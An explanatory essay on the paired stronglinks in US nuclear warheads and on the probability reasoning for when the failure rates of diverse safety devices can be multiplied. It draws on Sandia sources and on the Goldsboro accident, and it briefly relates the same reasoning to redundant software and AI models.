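# Paired Stronglinks and Common-Mode Failure: When the Failure Probabilities of Diverse Designs Can Be Multiplied

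## Why a nuclear warhead has two stronglinks

A stronglink is a rugged switch inside a nuclear warhead that blocks firing energy from the parts that would set the warhead off until it receives one specific enabling signal. The modern US design puts two stronglinks in series. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, give the two switches different mechanical designs to help keep their failures independent. If each switch had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in an accident, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be one in a million, which is the limit that US policy sets.

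The failure probabilities of two stronglinks can be multiplied only if the failures are independent, meaning that learning of one failure would not change the probability of the other. Both stronglinks in a warhead go through the same crash and the same fire, so their independence has to be justified. Software engineers had the same problem when separate teams wrote the same program, and researchers now have it with separately trained AI models.

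### The limits in the Walske letter

Until the late 1950s, crews kept the fissile material for US nuclear weapons in a removable capsule and inserted it shortly before use, so a bomb that crashed without its capsule could not produce a nuclear explosion. Sealed-pit weapons, which arrived in 1957, contain their nuclear material from the day of manufacture. They need less maintenance and suit ballistic missiles, where nobody can insert a capsule in flight. Without a removable capsule, the weapon's safety depended on switches that kept firing energy away from the detonators.

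Those switches had a poor record. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* explains that damaged wiring could operate many of them as easily as the crew could. Other devices opened when they sensed the acceleration or air pressure of a real delivery, but a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same conditions as one the crew drops on purpose. That happened over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, when a B-52 carrying two weapons broke up in the air. Weaver, relying on a 1969 memo by the Sandia engineer Parker Jones, reports that one of the bombs had four safety mechanisms and that this single accident damaged or activated three of them, leaving only a switch set to "safe".

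Two later B-52 crashes, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968, scattered radioactive material over a wide area. Neither produced a nuclear explosion, and none of the 32 recorded US nuclear weapon accidents has. But less than two months after Thule, on March 14, 1968, Carl Walske wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of building the weapons. Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the body through which the military set requirements for them. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reprints the text. It limits the probability that component malfunctions cause a premature nuclear detonation before the weapon has received its prearm signal, which for a missile warhead was the physical acceleration of launch. The limits are:

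- in normal environments, 1 in 10⁹ per warhead lifetime;
- in abnormal environments, 1 in 10⁶ per warhead exposure or accident.

Normal environments are the conditions of storage, transport and operation that the military expects, in which the weapon must both stay safe and work. Abnormal environments are accidents such as fire, lightning, submersion or a crash, in which the weapon must stay safe but does not have to work afterward.

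By specifying units, the letter settled a disagreement about how to express the risk. Before 1968, Weaver writes, some agencies calculated the risk on the assumption that an accident had already occurred, while others multiplied in the small probability of the accident. It was often unclear whether a published figure covered one weapon or all of them, or a year or a lifetime. An early Defense Department study had recommended a ceiling of 1 in 125 per year for the accidental explosion of an atomic bomb. Walske's figure of one in a million assumes that an accident has occurred, so a designer cannot meet it by relying on the rarity of bomber crashes. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, quotes nearly the same two limits from a 2009 Department of Energy order.

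### Isolation, incompatibility, inoperability

Walske's letter set a numerical requirement and left the laboratories to decide how to meet it. Sandia formed a safety group in the same year, and the group soon decided that it could not show by calculation that its existing weapons met the one-in-a-million requirement, because too few of them had been in accidents to give meaningful statistics. The engineers instead studied how the hardware behaved when it burned, and were surprised to find that some short circuits led to more dangerous faults. Earlier designers had assumed, Donnell writes, that soldered joints would open in an accident, or that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. Weaver describes a "burned board room" where the group showed managers and visiting officials circuit boards that had melted and made new connections.

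This led to a design philosophy called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, or ENDS. Its premise is that nobody can list every possible accident, so safety should rest on a few parts that respond predictably to damage. It has three principles. *Isolation* means enclosing the parts critical to detonation inside a barrier that keeps out any energy that could set them off. Sandia calls the enclosed space the exclusion region. Since the weapon must also work when the president orders it, the barrier needs a gate, which is the stronglink. *Incompatibility* means that whatever opens the gate must be unlike anything an accident could supply. *Inoperability* means that some part the weapon needs in order to detonate must fail permanently before the barrier and the gate do.

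A stronglink has four working parts. The driver turns the incoming signal into motion, the pattern discriminator checks whether the signal is correct, the energy control element blocks the firing energy or lets it through, and the monitor reports which state the switch is in. The correct signal is called the *unique signal*. Engineers choose its pattern to be very unlikely to occur by chance, in ordinary service or in a wreck. According to Weaver, the weapon does not hold this pattern until the aircraft or missile crew deliberately arms it, and a stronglink that receives a wrong pattern locks permanently in the safe position. Donnell's slides for his paper show an architecture in which the two stronglinks respond to different signals, one expressing human intent and the other derived from the weapon's trajectory.

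The weapon cannot detonate without its *weaklink*, which is designed to fail well before the stronglinks do. Designers guarantee this by choosing a material property, such as a melting point. In an example from Donnell's slides, a weaklink capacitor fails at 300°F (about 150°C) and the stronglink at 1,100°F (about 590°C). A stronglink, a weaklink and the barrier together form a safety subsystem, which is meant to keep the weapon safe without help from any other subsystem.

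### A notional warhead in three situations

Wolfgang uses an invented warhead, which he says represents no US design, to show what each part does. Signals from the missile enter through the barrier and meet three switches in a row: an ordinary on/off safety switch, a stronglink drawn as a combination lock, and a stronglink drawn as a padlock. Each has a failure probability of 10⁻³ or less, where failure means enabling too early. The weaklink, drawn as an ice cream bar, comes after the switches and must be present and undamaged for the weapon to fire.

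| | Normal use | Downed power line | Power line and fuel fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety switch | 10⁻³ | assumed bypassed | assumed bypassed |
| Combination-lock stronglink | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | unknown, worse than 10⁻³ |
| Padlock stronglink | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | unknown, worse than 10⁻³ |
| Weaklink | intact | intact | melted |
| Limit to meet | 10⁻⁹ per lifetime | 10⁻⁶ per accident | 10⁻⁶ per accident |
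| What meets it | all three switches | both stronglinks | the weaklink |

In normal use, each of the three switches contributes a factor of a thousand, and together they give the one in a billion that Walske asked for. For a truck accident that brings a live power line into contact with the warhead, Wolfgang assumes that the ordinary switch is damaged and lets current through, since designers do not expect it to survive abuse. That leaves the two stronglinks, which together give one in a million.

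The weaklink gives no protection in this electrical accident. Without heat, it stays intact, and the warhead could still fire if energy reached the right parts. The whole safety claim therefore rests on the two stronglinks and on the assumption that they fail independently.

The argument is different in a fuel fire. Both stronglinks will eventually soften, and Wolfgang no longer credits them with 10⁻³ each, saying only that their safety drops to some unknown, lower level. By then the weaklink has melted, so the warhead cannot work whatever state the stronglinks are in. Engineers call this the thermal race, and Wolfgang illustrates it by asking whether a steel combination lock or an ice cream bar melts sooner. He gives no failure probability for the weaklink, arguing instead that it fails well before the stronglinks do, which requires no multiplication of probabilities.

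So the worst-looking accident need not be the most dangerous one, a point Donnell's slides also make. A fierce fire destroys the weaklink, which leaves the warhead inoperable. An accident that damages the warhead without triggering a weaklink leaves it operable, and safety then depends on the stronglinks. Designers can add weaklinks to cover more kinds of accident. Weaver says that an ENDS weapon typically has at least one that responds to heat, and that the approach encourages others, such as ones that respond to impact or crushing.

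Public sources show only in outline how closely real warheads follow the drawing. ENDS spread slowly, because the laboratories and the military mostly introduced it as they designed new weapons and retired or modernized old ones. In 1990 only half the stockpile had it, by Weaver's account. In 2012 Wolfgang wrote that all modern US systems followed its principles. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, published in 2026, requests money for seven simultaneous warhead modernization programs, including the B61-13 gravity bomb, which is in full-scale production. Official statements about these weapons describe safety in general terms. Hoagland, testifying to the Senate in 2025 for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that runs the programs, credited the B61-12 bomb with "updated non-nuclear components and improved safety". Sandia National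 Laboratories' *B61-13 1st Production Unit Completed Ahead of Schedule* (2025) describes the newer bomb as keeping the B61-12's modern safety features. Weaver had written earlier that the B61-12 would get new stronglinks and weaklinks, but that more substantial safety proposals for it were rejected because of cost and development time. The B61-13 therefore probably carries the same newer stronglinks, but this is an inference.

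### Two switches at one in a thousand

Wolfgang argues against relying on a single switch with a failure probability of one in a million because it would be much harder and more expensive to build and almost impossible to verify. Showing by test that a part fails less than once in a million trials would destroy tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the United States would ever make for the weapons themselves. A failure rate below one in a thousand is at least close to what a test program could verify.

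A failure probability of 10⁻³ is only just within reach of testing. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, notes that showing it with 50% confidence would take about 700 tests without a failure, and that this would cover one subsystem in one particular set of conditions. He therefore writes that Sandia *asserts* nuclear safety, based on engineering from first principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. The figure of one in a thousand is also an assertion of this kind, but it is modest enough that engineers who know the mechanism can defend it, whereas one in a million would be very hard to defend.

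Walske's letter does not require this arrangement. A single device that met the limit would satisfy the letter, and Wolfgang notes that it does not formally require independence. Ekman and colleagues, also writing from Sandia, call the use of several subsystems a matter of engineering judgment that the requirements do not dictate. Donnell, however, states as a rule that a weapon needs at least three safety subsystems, usually two for abnormal environments and one for normal ones. The two accounts are consistent because Donnell is describing Sandia's own design requirements, which exist to meet the government's limits. His three subsystems are the three switches in Wolfgang's drawing.

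There are reasons to stop at two stronglinks. Every safety switch in the firing path can also fail when the weapon is supposed to work, and the Army resisted an added switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s for that reason. Donnell's rules accordingly call for as few safety-critical features as possible while still covering everything. If each subsystem has a failure probability of 10⁻³, two is the smallest number that reaches one in a million.

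Using two stronglinks that each fail once in a thousand accidents, instead of one switch shown to fail less than once in a million, requires an extra assumption about how their failures are related. Weaver writes in his account of ENDS that engineers may multiply the figures only if the subsystems' failure modes are truly independent, and that this becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

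## When failure probabilities may be multiplied

Weaver's condition has an exact mathematical form. Let A be the event that one stronglink fails in an accident, and B the event that the other one does. For any two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The events are independent if P(B given A) equals P(B), and the formula then becomes the product rule, P(A) × P(B). Otherwise, P(A) has to be multiplied by the chance that B fails in the accidents that have already broken A, and those may well be the worst accidents.

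Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, defines independence in words, so the definition can be used even when the probabilities are unknown. Two things are independent if the occurrence of some state of one gives no information about how likely a state of the other is. Two stronglinks may therefore be dependent even if they have no contact and neither failure can cause the other, because an engineer who learns that A has failed has reason to think that the accident was severe and that B is more likely to have failed too.

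Brewer warns against confusing independent events with mutually exclusive ones, which cannot both happen. A coin cannot land heads and tails on the same toss, so seeing heads rules out tails. Mutually exclusive events are therefore strongly dependent. Two safety switches with mutually exclusive failures would be even better than two with independent failures, because they could never fail together. But an engineer would need a much stronger argument to claim that the failures are mutually exclusive.

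Physical separation, redundancy and diversity are also easy to mistake for independence. Physical separation puts distance or a barrier between two parts. Redundancy means having more than one part that can do the same job, and the parts may be identical. Diversity is redundancy in which the parts differ in design, so that one flaw or event is less likely to defeat all of them. Design drawings show whether a system has these properties, but they don't show independence, which is a relation between probabilities. Separation and diversity can help make failures independent, but the same fire can still heat two switches of different design at opposite ends of a warhead.

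### Common causes and common modes

Brewer defines a *common-cause failure* as the failure of several parts of a system because of the same event or type of event. It is also a *common-mode failure* if the parts fail in a similar manner. In his example of a common-mode failure, a maintenance worker follows a faulty procedure and leaves three identical valves open when they should be closed. In his example of a common-cause failure that is not common-mode, lightning strikes a system, and one part suffers a minor short circuit, another burns, another melts, and a part with a solenoid moves to an unsafe state.

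Brewer says that the distinction often does not matter. It never matters for the product rule, which depends only on the probabilities of failure and not on how the parts fail. It matters more when an engineer chooses a remedy. Different designs are a good defense against common-mode failures because they remove the weakness that the parts share. They do not help in the lightning example, where the parts already differ and a single strike still disables all of them.

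Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, quotes a stricter rule that P. D'Antonio wrote in 1998 for safety subsystems. It forbids "chain-of-events coupling", in which trouble in one subsystem leads to trouble in the next, and it forbids any single event from damaging or bypassing both. It also requires each subsystem to do its job even if the others have failed.

Brewer adds that people tend to overestimate how independent redundant arrangements are, and that sometimes the redundancy itself creates the dependence. Someone who checks a colleague's work usually expects to find few errors, so the checker is much more likely to make a mistake than the person who did the work. A factory may speed up production because it has added inspectors. In both cases, multiplying the original error rates would underestimate the combined failure probability.

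### The Goldsboro bombs

The Goldsboro crash of 1961 shows chain-of-events coupling. Weaver, drawing on Parker Jones's 1969 memo, counted three of the four safety mechanisms as lost, which left one switch. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) is more exact, reporting from the same memo that the aircraft's breakup made two of the three ineffective and that the other was already ineffective in the air.

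*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) reproduces part of a 1987 Sandia review by R. N. Brodie that explains how the mechanisms failed together. The crew were supposed to pull a safety pin from the cockpit before dropping the bomb. The breakup pulled the pin as the bomb bay twisted, and the bomb then fell out with its internal power available. The later steps, including the parachute, the timer and the firing signal on impact, followed because the bomb was now falling as it would in a real attack.

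Once the pin was out and the bomb was falling, the later steps were close to certain, so the probability of detonation was roughly the probability that the remaining switch was on. An analyst who had given each of four mechanisms a failure probability of, say, one in a thousand (an invented figure) and multiplied them would have underestimated it at one in a trillion.

That switch was not especially reliable. Weaver reports Jones's finding that weapons had flown with the same kind of switch enabled because of shorted wires or human error. Wellerstein quotes a Sandia film in which engineers put the number of inadvertent operations at "30-some". The switch's failure was also not clearly independent of the breakup, since an aircraft coming apart could plausibly short its wiring.

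The official assessment at the time was calmer, though it did not dispute the sequence of events. Bickelman (1961), in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*, wrote within weeks of the crash that the safety features of both bombs "behaved in a normal manner". He concluded that the breakup had pulled the pins on both bombs and that a switch in the "safe" position had prevented the first from detonating. Losing both pins to the same breakup is a common-mode failure across two weapons. (Brodie later wrote that only one bomb lost its pin, but Bickelman was on the team that examined the wreckage.) The second bomb had an additional obstacle to detonation because its parachute did not open and it hit the ground before its timer had run down.

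Bickelman recorded that the indicator on the second bomb's switch was at the armed setting, but the laboratory examination found that the switch had broken internally and that its contacts had apparently never moved to the armed position. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes the bomb as virtually armed because the impact had turned the indicator to the armed setting. That seems too strong, since the Archive's own summary adds that a detonation would have required the damaged contacts to be intact.

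Bickelman and Jones therefore agree on the main facts about the first bomb but disagree about how much credit the design deserves. Bickelman could call the outcome normal because the main safety switch worked. Jones asked how much protection remained after the breakup, which is the relevant question for anyone who wants to multiply probabilities. The remaining protection was one switch, and the fact that it held once is very little evidence of how often it would fail.

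### What a small correlation costs

Dependence does not have to be as strong as it was at Goldsboro to ruin a one-in-a-million claim. Suppose that two links each fail with probability p, and score each link 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The probability that both fail is the average of the product of the two scores, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. A score of this kind has variance p(1 − p), and the correlation r between the links is the covariance divided by that variance. So

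P(both fail) = p² + r p(1 − p).

With p = 10⁻³, the formula gives the following:

| Correlation r | Chance that B fails, given that A has | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.001 | 2 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 11 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 101 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | certain | 10⁻³ |

A correlation of 0.001 between the two links' failures doubles the risk that both fail, which puts it over the limit. At 0.01, a value that researchers in most fields would treat as zero, the risk is eleven times the limit. The risk that both links fail cannot exceed 10⁻³, the probability that a single link fails.

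Once r is much larger than p, the p² term is negligible, so the chance of a double failure is close to r × p. Adding the second link then multiplies the risk by about r instead of the p the designer expected. Compensating for this takes much more reliable links. To bring the pair's failure probability down to one in a million, each link would need a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ with r = 0.01, or about 10⁻⁵ with r = 0.1. Instead of the correlation, reliability engineers often estimate the beta factor, which is the share of a part's failures that hit its partner at the same time.

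The correlation can also be slightly negative. At about −0.001, the failures are mutually exclusive, so the chance of a double failure is zero.

### Averages over mild and severe accidents

Correlation can arise even when the two links have no effect on each other. Let X stand for the circumstances that both links share, such as the kind of accident and its severity, and let p₁(X) and p₂(X) be their failure probabilities in those circumstances. The links are *conditionally independent* if, once the circumstances are fixed, learning that one has failed gives no further information about the other. The chance that both fail in a particular kind of accident is then p₁(X) × p₂(X). Averaged over all accidents, it is

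P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(p₁(X), p₂(X)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average failure probabilities of the two links. The covariance is positive when the accidents that are hard on one link tend to be hard on the other.

For example, suppose that one accident in 100 is severe. In a severe accident each link fails one time in ten, independently of the other, and in any other accident neither link ever fails. Each link then has an average failure probability of 1/100 × 1/10, or 10⁻³, which appears to be what the designer needs. But the probability that both fail is 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times the product of the averages and about the same as the table's value for a correlation of 0.1. If A has failed, the accident must have been severe, so the chance that B has also failed is one in ten.

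The covariance can also be negative. Suppose that half of all accidents crush the weapon and half burn it. Link A fails in 2 out of 1,000 crushes and never in a fire, while link B fails in 2 out of 1,000 fires and never in a crush. Each link's average failure probability is 10⁻³, but they never fail together. The weaknesses of real switches will not be so neatly separated, because a violent enough accident makes any mechanism more likely to fail, but designers build the two links differently to get this effect. Models of why separately written programs fail together use the same algebra, with the program's input in place of the accident.

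The two links' failures may not be independent even when X is fixed. For instance, a fragment of one link could jam the other. The formula then needs another term, the average over kinds of accident of the covariance that remains within each kind. Defining X in more detail, to include a bad production batch or a careless maintenance crew, sometimes removes this term, but analysts can include only the shared circumstances they have thought of.

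### A limit that holds in every accident

The links in the example met the target of 10⁻³ on average but missed it badly in severe accidents. A limit that applies to every accident rules this out. If neither link's failure probability exceeds 10⁻³ in any circumstances, and the links are conditionally independent, then the probability that both fail is at most 10⁻⁶ in every kind of accident, and therefore at most 10⁻⁶ on average. The covariance may still be positive, because some accidents may be worse than others for both links, but it cannot raise the overall probability of both failing above 10⁻⁶.

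This is a much harder requirement. The links in the example would have to improve a hundredfold in severe accidents, from one failure in ten to one in a thousand, and their average failure probability would then be 10⁻⁵. Brewer set a requirement of this kind in 2009, when he wrote that the safety level of 10⁻⁶ follows if two subsystems respond independently, at the 10⁻³ level, to *all* abnormal environments.

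The limit has to hold in every accident that leaves the warhead able to detonate. It does not have to hold in a fuel fire, where the melted weaklink keeps the warhead safe whatever the stronglinks do.

This is still hard to show because nobody can list those accidents. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) describes how earlier analysts tried to calculate the risk with large tables of probabilities and computer models. The models dealt with a weapon's response to a single environment, and Plummer and Greenwood ask how they could have handled credible combinations. A crash that crushes a weapon and then burns it counts as a separate circumstance, because a switch that meets its limit in separate crush and fire tests may not meet it when one follows the other.

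### Links in series and majority votes

Two stronglinks in series block the firing energy as long as either one holds, so the system is unsafe only if both fail. Groups of programs or AI models often use majority voting instead, where three of them answer the same question and the system follows the majority. The majority can be wrong if two of the three are. If each fails independently with probability p, the probability that at least two fail is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶ when p is 10⁻³. This is about three times the probability that two links in series both fail, because any of three pairs can cause the failure.

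The next table compares these arrangements when the failures are independent and when they follow the earlier example, in which one case in 100 is severe and each part fails in a tenth of the severe cases.

| Arrangement | Independent failures | One case in 100 severe |
|---|---|---|
| One part alone | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Two in series | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Majority of three | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three in series | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |

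Two links in series are at least as safe as the better of the two, however strongly their failures depend on each other. Majority voting has no such guarantee, and a majority can be wrong more often than a single program. If three programs each give the wrong answer 60% of the time on some difficult kind of input, independently of one another, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time. Across all inputs, if each program fails with probability p, the chance that at least two of the three fail can be as high as 1.5p, which happens when failures occur only in pairs.

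Designers accept this because links in series protect against only one kind of error, and each added link makes the weapon more likely to fail on a genuine order. A majority vote tolerates one mistaken member, whether the mistake is a false alarm or a missed alarm. Two wrong members always agree when the answer is yes or no, but when the answers are numbers or text, they may give different wrong answers and leave no majority. The system can detect that, so the vote can do better than the table suggests.

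### What testing can establish

If a part fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, engineers need about 3/p trials without a failure, which brings this chance down to 5%. That is about 3,000 trials for 10⁻³ and about 3 million for 10⁻⁶. The 700 tests that Brewer gives for 10⁻³ come from the same formula with 50% confidence.

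Suppose engineers test each stronglink separately 3,000 times and see no failures. They can then say with 95% confidence that each link's failure probability under the test conditions is at most 10⁻³. Both links can't fail together more often than either one fails, so the tests show only that the probability of a joint failure is between zero and 10⁻³. Every row of the correlation table is consistent with these results.

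Engineers have to put both links through the same trial to learn about joint failures. If each link's true failure probability is one in a thousand per trial, they would need about 30,000 joint trials without a double failure to rule out a correlation of 0.1, and about 270,000 to rule out 0.01. Directly showing that the pair meets 10⁻⁶ would take 3 million trials, as many as a single switch would need to meet the same requirement. Splitting the requirement between two links therefore saves testing only if the engineers have some reason besides joint trials to believe the links fail independently.

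The choice of test conditions also matters. In the example with severe accidents, engineers who tested only in the other 99% of accidents would never see a failure. In severe conditions, 29 trials would give them a 95% chance of seeing at least one. When engineers can run only a few tests, it is therefore better to run them in the harshest conditions in which the warhead could still fire than in a representative sample of accidents.

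The accident record cannot fill the gap. By the same formula, 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion show only that the probability of one is below about 9% per accident, at 95% confidence. Even this bound is too low, because some of the early weapons had no nuclear capsule inside them and could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

Brewer's 2014 slides acknowledge that the textbook definition of independence assumes enough observed data in every relevant context and gives little help where data are sparse or do not exist. He quotes a statistics textbook by Larsen and Marx, who call declaring events independent on any other grounds "a necessarily subjective endeavor." He still thinks engineers can justify a claim of independence, but only with a rigorous technical basis that covers both normal and abnormal environments. He looks for that basis in differences between the two subsystems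 in function, timing and physical isolation.

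## How two stronglinks are made different

Engineers can make a design diverse by requiring two stronglinks to use different mechanisms or different metals, and an inspector can check the finished parts for these differences. Brewer listed most of the available differences in 2009, and Plummer and Greenwood added differences in the weaklink and in the way energy crosses the open switch. Each difference makes a particular kind of shared failure less likely.

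| What differs between the links | Shared failure that becomes less likely |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | One design flaw lets both switches move |
| Enabling information | One false signal opens both |
| Form of energy controlled | One kind of stray energy gets past both |
| Weaklink | One weaklink survives too long and leaves both links without a backup |
| Materials | One temperature or one bad batch weakens both |
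| Location or orientation | One local fire, or a blow from one direction, damages both |
| Timing | One brief event operates both |
| Design team | One mistaken assumption goes into both |

Most of these differences take up space in a crowded warhead. Plummer and Greenwood write that two stronglinks in series generally have different types of mechanism. Designers would also like different energy couplings and weaklinks, but cannot always include them because space is short and a second acceptable weaklink is hard to find.

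### Intent and trajectory

The two links often open in response to signals from different sources. Spray and Cooper (1993), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, call a safety subsystem an "intent" subsystem if a person enters its unique signal directly. In a "trajectory" subsystem, sensors detect the conditions of a real launch or drop, and equipment then generates or releases the signal.

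The Goldsboro accident showed why trajectory alone is a poor guide, because an accidental fall resembles a real drop. Donnell writes that the unique signal was the answer because it gives an unambiguous sign of human intent. The trajectory link covers the opposite error. If someone sends the intent signal by mistake while the weapon is on a parked aircraft, there is no flight to open that link.

### The published generations

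The first pair of stronglinks, the MC2969 Intent Stronglink and the MC2935 Trajectory Stronglink, dates from the early 1970s. Their signals came from different sources, and the MC2969 had an unusual pattern discriminator. Most stronglinks lock after one wrong event, but operators can reset the MC2969 because some delivery systems needed a way to reverse the enabling step. Spray and Cooper explain that a switch that allows repeated attempts needs a longer pattern, so the MC2969 has 47 events instead of the usual 24. The designers wanted the switch to be very unlikely to open even if an electrical fault operated it as fast as possible for 30 days.

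The two first-generation stronglinks also had a lot in common. Both blocked the firing energy with sets of electrical contacts, and both relied on the same capacitor as their weaklink in a fire. Plummer and Greenwood note that the capacitor was not always close to the stronglinks, so uneven heating could affect a stronglink before the capacitor failed.

The second generation followed in the early 1980s. Its main purpose was to improve safety, though engineers also wanted fewer parts for lower cost and better reliability. The firing set, which stores and delivers the firing energy, connects to the detonators by cables that pass through the barrier around the nuclear explosives. Stronglinks inside the firing set cannot protect cables outside it, and engineers could think of several accidents that would expose those cables. Lawrence Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design the nuclear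 explosives, therefore developed a stronglink that sits at the detonators. It holds a small explosive pellet out of line so that a detonator cannot set off the main charge. The pellet is also the weaklink for heat.

Two weapons used this detonator stronglink in series with an electrical-contact stronglink in the firing set. This is the most diverse of the published pairs. The firing-set link blocks electrical energy, and the detonator link interrupts the explosive path. Because they are in different places, one still keeps the detonators safe if an accident tears the firing set away from the explosives. The detonator link has its own weaklink, and different laboratories probably designed the two stronglinks, since Sandia normally supplied the firing system. Both use the general stronglink scheme, in which solenoids or motors drive a mechanical pattern discriminator.

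A high enough voltage can also jump the open gap between electrical contacts. The other second-generation design, the MC3831 dual magnetic stronglink, replaced the contacts with a transformer that passes energy only when the stronglinks have moved pieces of ferrite, a magnetic material, into place between its cores. Both links controlled the same form of energy and sat together in the middle of the firing set, and a capacitor again served as the thermal weaklink. By the list of differences above, the MC3831's two links were less different from each other than those of the detonator pair.

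The less diverse pair may still have been the safer choice for some accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diverse pair has a correlation of 0.01 and each link fails once in 1,000 accidents. Both then fail about 11 times in a million. If a less diverse pair has a correlation of 0.05 but each link fails only once in 10,000 accidents, both fail about 5 times in a million. Engineers can reasonably give up some diversity for more reliable links if they know roughly how much dependence they are adding, but that is hard to estimate.

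The W76-1, a submarine missile warhead that entered production in 2006, combines the two technologies. According to Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*, it has one electrical and one magnetic stronglink, each with its own unique signal. Its third safety component is a launch accelerometer, which closes its circuits only if the missile performs as it should. Using both types of stronglink takes more work, because Sandia has to design two mechanisms and the government's Kansas City Plant has to build both. The electrical one alone has 250 pieces. Donnell wrote in 2011 that many safety components in the stockpile were still first-generation devices from the 1970s.

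### Function, time and physical separation

In 2014 Brewer sorted the differences into three kinds of independence:

- *Functional* independence increases when two parts change state through different types of energy, logic, materials, mechanisms or methods of operation.
- *Temporal* independence increases when designers control the times at which the parts can change state.
- *Physical* independence increases when the changes have to happen on different sides of a barrier or a substantial structure.

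All three are differences in design rather than independence itself. Brewer calls them useful in the search for "tendencies toward independence" and says that they overlap.

His example of temporal independence uses two interlocks, which are catches that have to release before a switch can operate. A thick fluid slows the interlock in subsystem 1, so it needs 10 seconds to move. The interlock in subsystem 2 can operate only after the one in subsystem 1, and it has a spring pin that latches again unless something operates it within 300 milliseconds. A single push can't operate both interlocks, because a sharp jolt is over too soon to move the damped one and a slow, steady force is too slow for the spring pin.

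Real accidents can have several phases, though. Donnell writes that designers should assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may come together or one after another, in the worst possible order. Timing therefore rules out some of the accidents that could affect both links, but not all of them. Brewer argues that designers need all three kinds of independence more when data are sparse and the consequences are severe, and both are true of nuclear weapons.

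### Why each link has its own pattern

A unique signal is a sequence of two types of events, labeled A and B. If an accident generated each event like a fair coin toss, it would match a given 24-event pattern about once in 17 million attempts. But a damaged circuit may favor one event over the other. Spray and Cooper consider a bad pattern of 23 A's followed by one B. If the circuit has a 23 in 24 chance of producing A each time, the chance of a match rises to about 1 in 64.

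The pattern therefore needs roughly equal numbers of A's and B's. When the numbers are equal, any bias toward A or B makes an accidental match less likely than it would be with a fair coin. The same rule applies to pairs of successive events, in case each event depends on the one before. This sets an upper limit on the probability of an accidental match that holds for every bias of these kinds, so nobody has to guess how a particular wreck will behave.

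More complicated regularities could still raise the chance of a match. Spray and Cooper allow for this by choosing a pattern long enough to tolerate a hundredfold or thousandfold increase in that chance. Even after a thousandfold increase, it would be about 1 in 17,000, which is below their target for the whole subsystem of one failure in 1,000 to 10,000. Other traffic on the communication line can also affect the chance of a match. Analysts frequently neglect this dependence, but *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission*, a Sandia report, includes a mathematical model of it.

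If both stronglinks used the same pattern, an accident would have to generate it only once, and one stray connection could then carry it to the other link. Spray and Cooper call this an obvious common-mode failure. Sending the same pattern to the second link at a different voltage or in a different type of message would not help, because ordinary equipment routinely translates between such formats. The patterns themselves have to differ, with as few shared stretches as possible. Designers also treat a pattern with its A's and B's swapped as the same pattern, since a fault could easily swap them. They don't use one weapon design's intent pattern as another's trajectory pattern, because the same ship or aircraft might carry both.

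For a similar reason, designers keep the patterns out of the electronics that connect the crew to the weapon. In an accident, a stored copy could supply the correct signal. Partial information about the pattern is also a problem, because equipment that filtered out wrong events would stop the stronglink from receiving the wrong event that locks it. Spray and Cooper recommend keeping the whole pattern in a separate component, such as a memory key or card, which the operator inserts only when using the weapon. The equipment then passes on one event at a time and treats every event alike. To check a design, engineers ask which parts they would have to modify if the pattern changed, because any such part contains some information about the pattern.

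The rule has exceptions. The steel teeth in a stronglink's discriminator encode its pattern, as a lock's mechanism encodes its combination. Equipment beyond the operator's controls supplies the trajectory signal, so it must generate the signal or store it until flight. Spray and Cooper also describe an aircraft-delivered weapon that stores the intent signal after the crew sends it, so that the crew can still cancel before release.

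### The human decision behind both signals

Spray and Cooper say that every safety subsystem must trace back to a human action. This includes the trajectory subsystem, because a person starts the flight that produces its signal. When the president orders the weapon's use, both links are supposed to open, so their openings are strongly dependent by design. The danger is that a crew member who misunderstood an order might also open both links by sending the intent signal and then launching.

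Brewer's 2009 slides describe three ways for the crew to provide the patterns. Two people could each enter one, one person could enter both, or the crew could enter a short code from which equipment generates most of the rest. A person who enters both patterns can repeat the same misunderstanding in each. A short code depends on equipment that already knows much of the pattern, and Spray and Cooper reject keyboard entry partly for this reason. Brewer recommends providing the patterns only when the operation requires them, storing nothing beforehand, and requiring at least two distinct human actions. This reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it, because two people can still act on the same mistaken order.

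The intent link also stops protecting the weapon before the weapon is used. Spray and Cooper assume that a subsystem loses its safety function in accidents as soon as the operator inserts its signal. If an aircraft crashed after that, only the trajectory link would remain, and a crash can resemble a delivery. The official limit of one in a million allows for this. In the version that Donnell quotes, it applies only before the weapon receives its enabling signals. An argument based on two links therefore covers the weapon only until the crew begins trying to use it.

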